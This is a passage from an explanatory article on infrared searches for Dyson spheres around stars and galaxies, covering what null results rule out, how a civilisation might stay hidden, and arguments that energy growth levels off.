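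### What finding nothing rules out

| Targets | Share of starlight needed for detection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 galaxies, 2015 | 50 to 85 per cent | None found |
| About 20,000 galaxies, 2026 | Nominally 1.7 to 2.9 per cent | Upper limits only |
| 129 galaxies, 2026 | 4 to 5 per cent if quiescent, 20 per cent if star-forming | None found |
| Five million stars, 2024 | 10 per cent | Seven candidates, none confirmed |

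If a search of N galaxies would have detected a certain kind of civilisation but finds none, then with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than about 3/N of galaxies contain one. For the 2015 survey, this limit is one galaxy in 33,000. For the sample of 129 galaxies, Curtis and colleagues calculate that at most 2.6 per cent contain swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight.

The star search does not translate into a limit so easily, because it could have missed shells too faint for WISE and would probably have rejected a real shell next to another infrared source as a blend. An earlier Hephaistos study of more than 100 million stars set upper limits as low as one star in 100,000, but only for the types of shell that are easiest to see.

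Waste-heat searches can still miss very large energy users. A civilisation that took 1 per cent of the light of a galaxy like the Milky Way would rank at about 2.9 on Sagan's scale, and neither Ĝ search in the table would have detected it. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a neighbouring galaxy, using their method on the Sun's surroundings. The astronomer could confidently detect humanity only after it had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 5 to 10 parsecs.

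An empty search could also be explained by civilisations being extremely rare, in which case it would not be evidence about what they would want. It counts against premise 3 only to the extent that many civilisations exist and have had time to spread.

### How a civilisation could stay hidden

WISE would not detect a colder shell. At 30 kelvin, the shell would be brightest near 100 micrometres, far beyond the telescope's longest wavelength. But a shell that cold around the Sun would have to be 172 times as far out as the Earth. It would need about 30,000 times as much material as the one at 394 kelvin and could erase only 14 times as many bits. The astronomer Brian Lacki looked for whole galaxies behind a screen barely warmer than the cosmic background. According to Curtis and colleagues, he found none among roughly three million galaxies, but he searched only for completely enclosed ones.

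Wright's small, hot shells may be too hot for Project Hephaistos to have found, since it did not look for anything above 700 kelvin. A civilisation could also enclose only dim stars, which provide little of a galaxy's light but last far longer than bright ones. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) recommends red dwarfs as hosts because their energy supply is so stable.

Storing the heat in matter, as Bennett, Hanson and Riedel suggested for entropy, would not hide a full shell for long, because the Sun's output would warm an Earth's mass of rock by one kelvin every 16 seconds. Reversible computers need far less power, but they don't change what happens to light that a shell has already absorbed. Using them, or waiting for a colder universe, helps a civilisation stay hidden only if it leaves most of the starlight alone.

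### Growth that levels off

Some critics of the scale doubt that energy use keeps growing. In 2022 the astrobiologists Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett applied a model of city growth to entire planets. Wealth and innovation in cities tend to rise faster than population, and in simplified form the demand for energy then follows

dP/dt = aP^β, with β greater than 1.

Unlike ordinary exponential growth, this kind of growth reaches infinity at a definite date. If β is 1.15 and growth starts at 2 per cent a year, that date is 333 years away. New inventions can postpone it, but each one delays it by less than the last. Wong and Bartlett argue that a civilisation either collapses or recognises the danger and gives up growth for stability, and would be hard to detect in both cases. The weak point of the argument is the exponent, which comes from cities on one planet and may not apply to whole civilisations.

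Others argue that demand for energy could level off once people have enough. Ravi Kopparapu and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a large population could live well on far less energy than a star provides, and so might never build anything like a Dyson shell. Ten billion people each using 10 kilowatts, roughly the present American level, would need 10¹⁴ watts, or 0.8 on Sagan's scale. Past growth cannot show whether demand will level off. If energy use follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 10¹⁴ watts, humanity is a fifth of the way up, and the growth rate would still be 80 per cent of its early value.

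Heat also limits growth on a planet's surface. If humanity's use of fuel grew by 2 per cent a year, the heat alone would raise the temperature at which the Earth radiates by about 0.6 kelvin after two centuries, and by 48 kelvin after 440 years. Growth in fuel use would have to stop or move into space.

Defenders of the searches reply that one exception is enough. Wright quotes Dyson's 1966 remark that, however big or crazy a project is, "one out of a million technological societies" might feel driven to do it, if physics allows. With five million independent civilisations and odds of one in a million each, the chance that at least one expands is over 99 per cent, but with ten civilisations it is one in 100,000. The reply therefore depends on there being many civilisations that choose independently. It fails if something stops all of them from expanding, as Wong and Bartlett's crisis might.

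Expansion alone would not make a civilisation visible either. Curtis and colleagues note that settlers moving at a thousandth to a hundredth of the speed of light could cross a galaxy within about 100 million years, so nearly every galaxy should be either unsettled or fully settled. But if settlers reached all of a galaxy's 100 billion stars and their power use levelled off at 10¹⁴ watts per star, they would use only about a trillionth of the galaxy's light. The most sensitive search can detect use of 4 per cent, so each settlement would have to use 40 billion times as much power to be detected.
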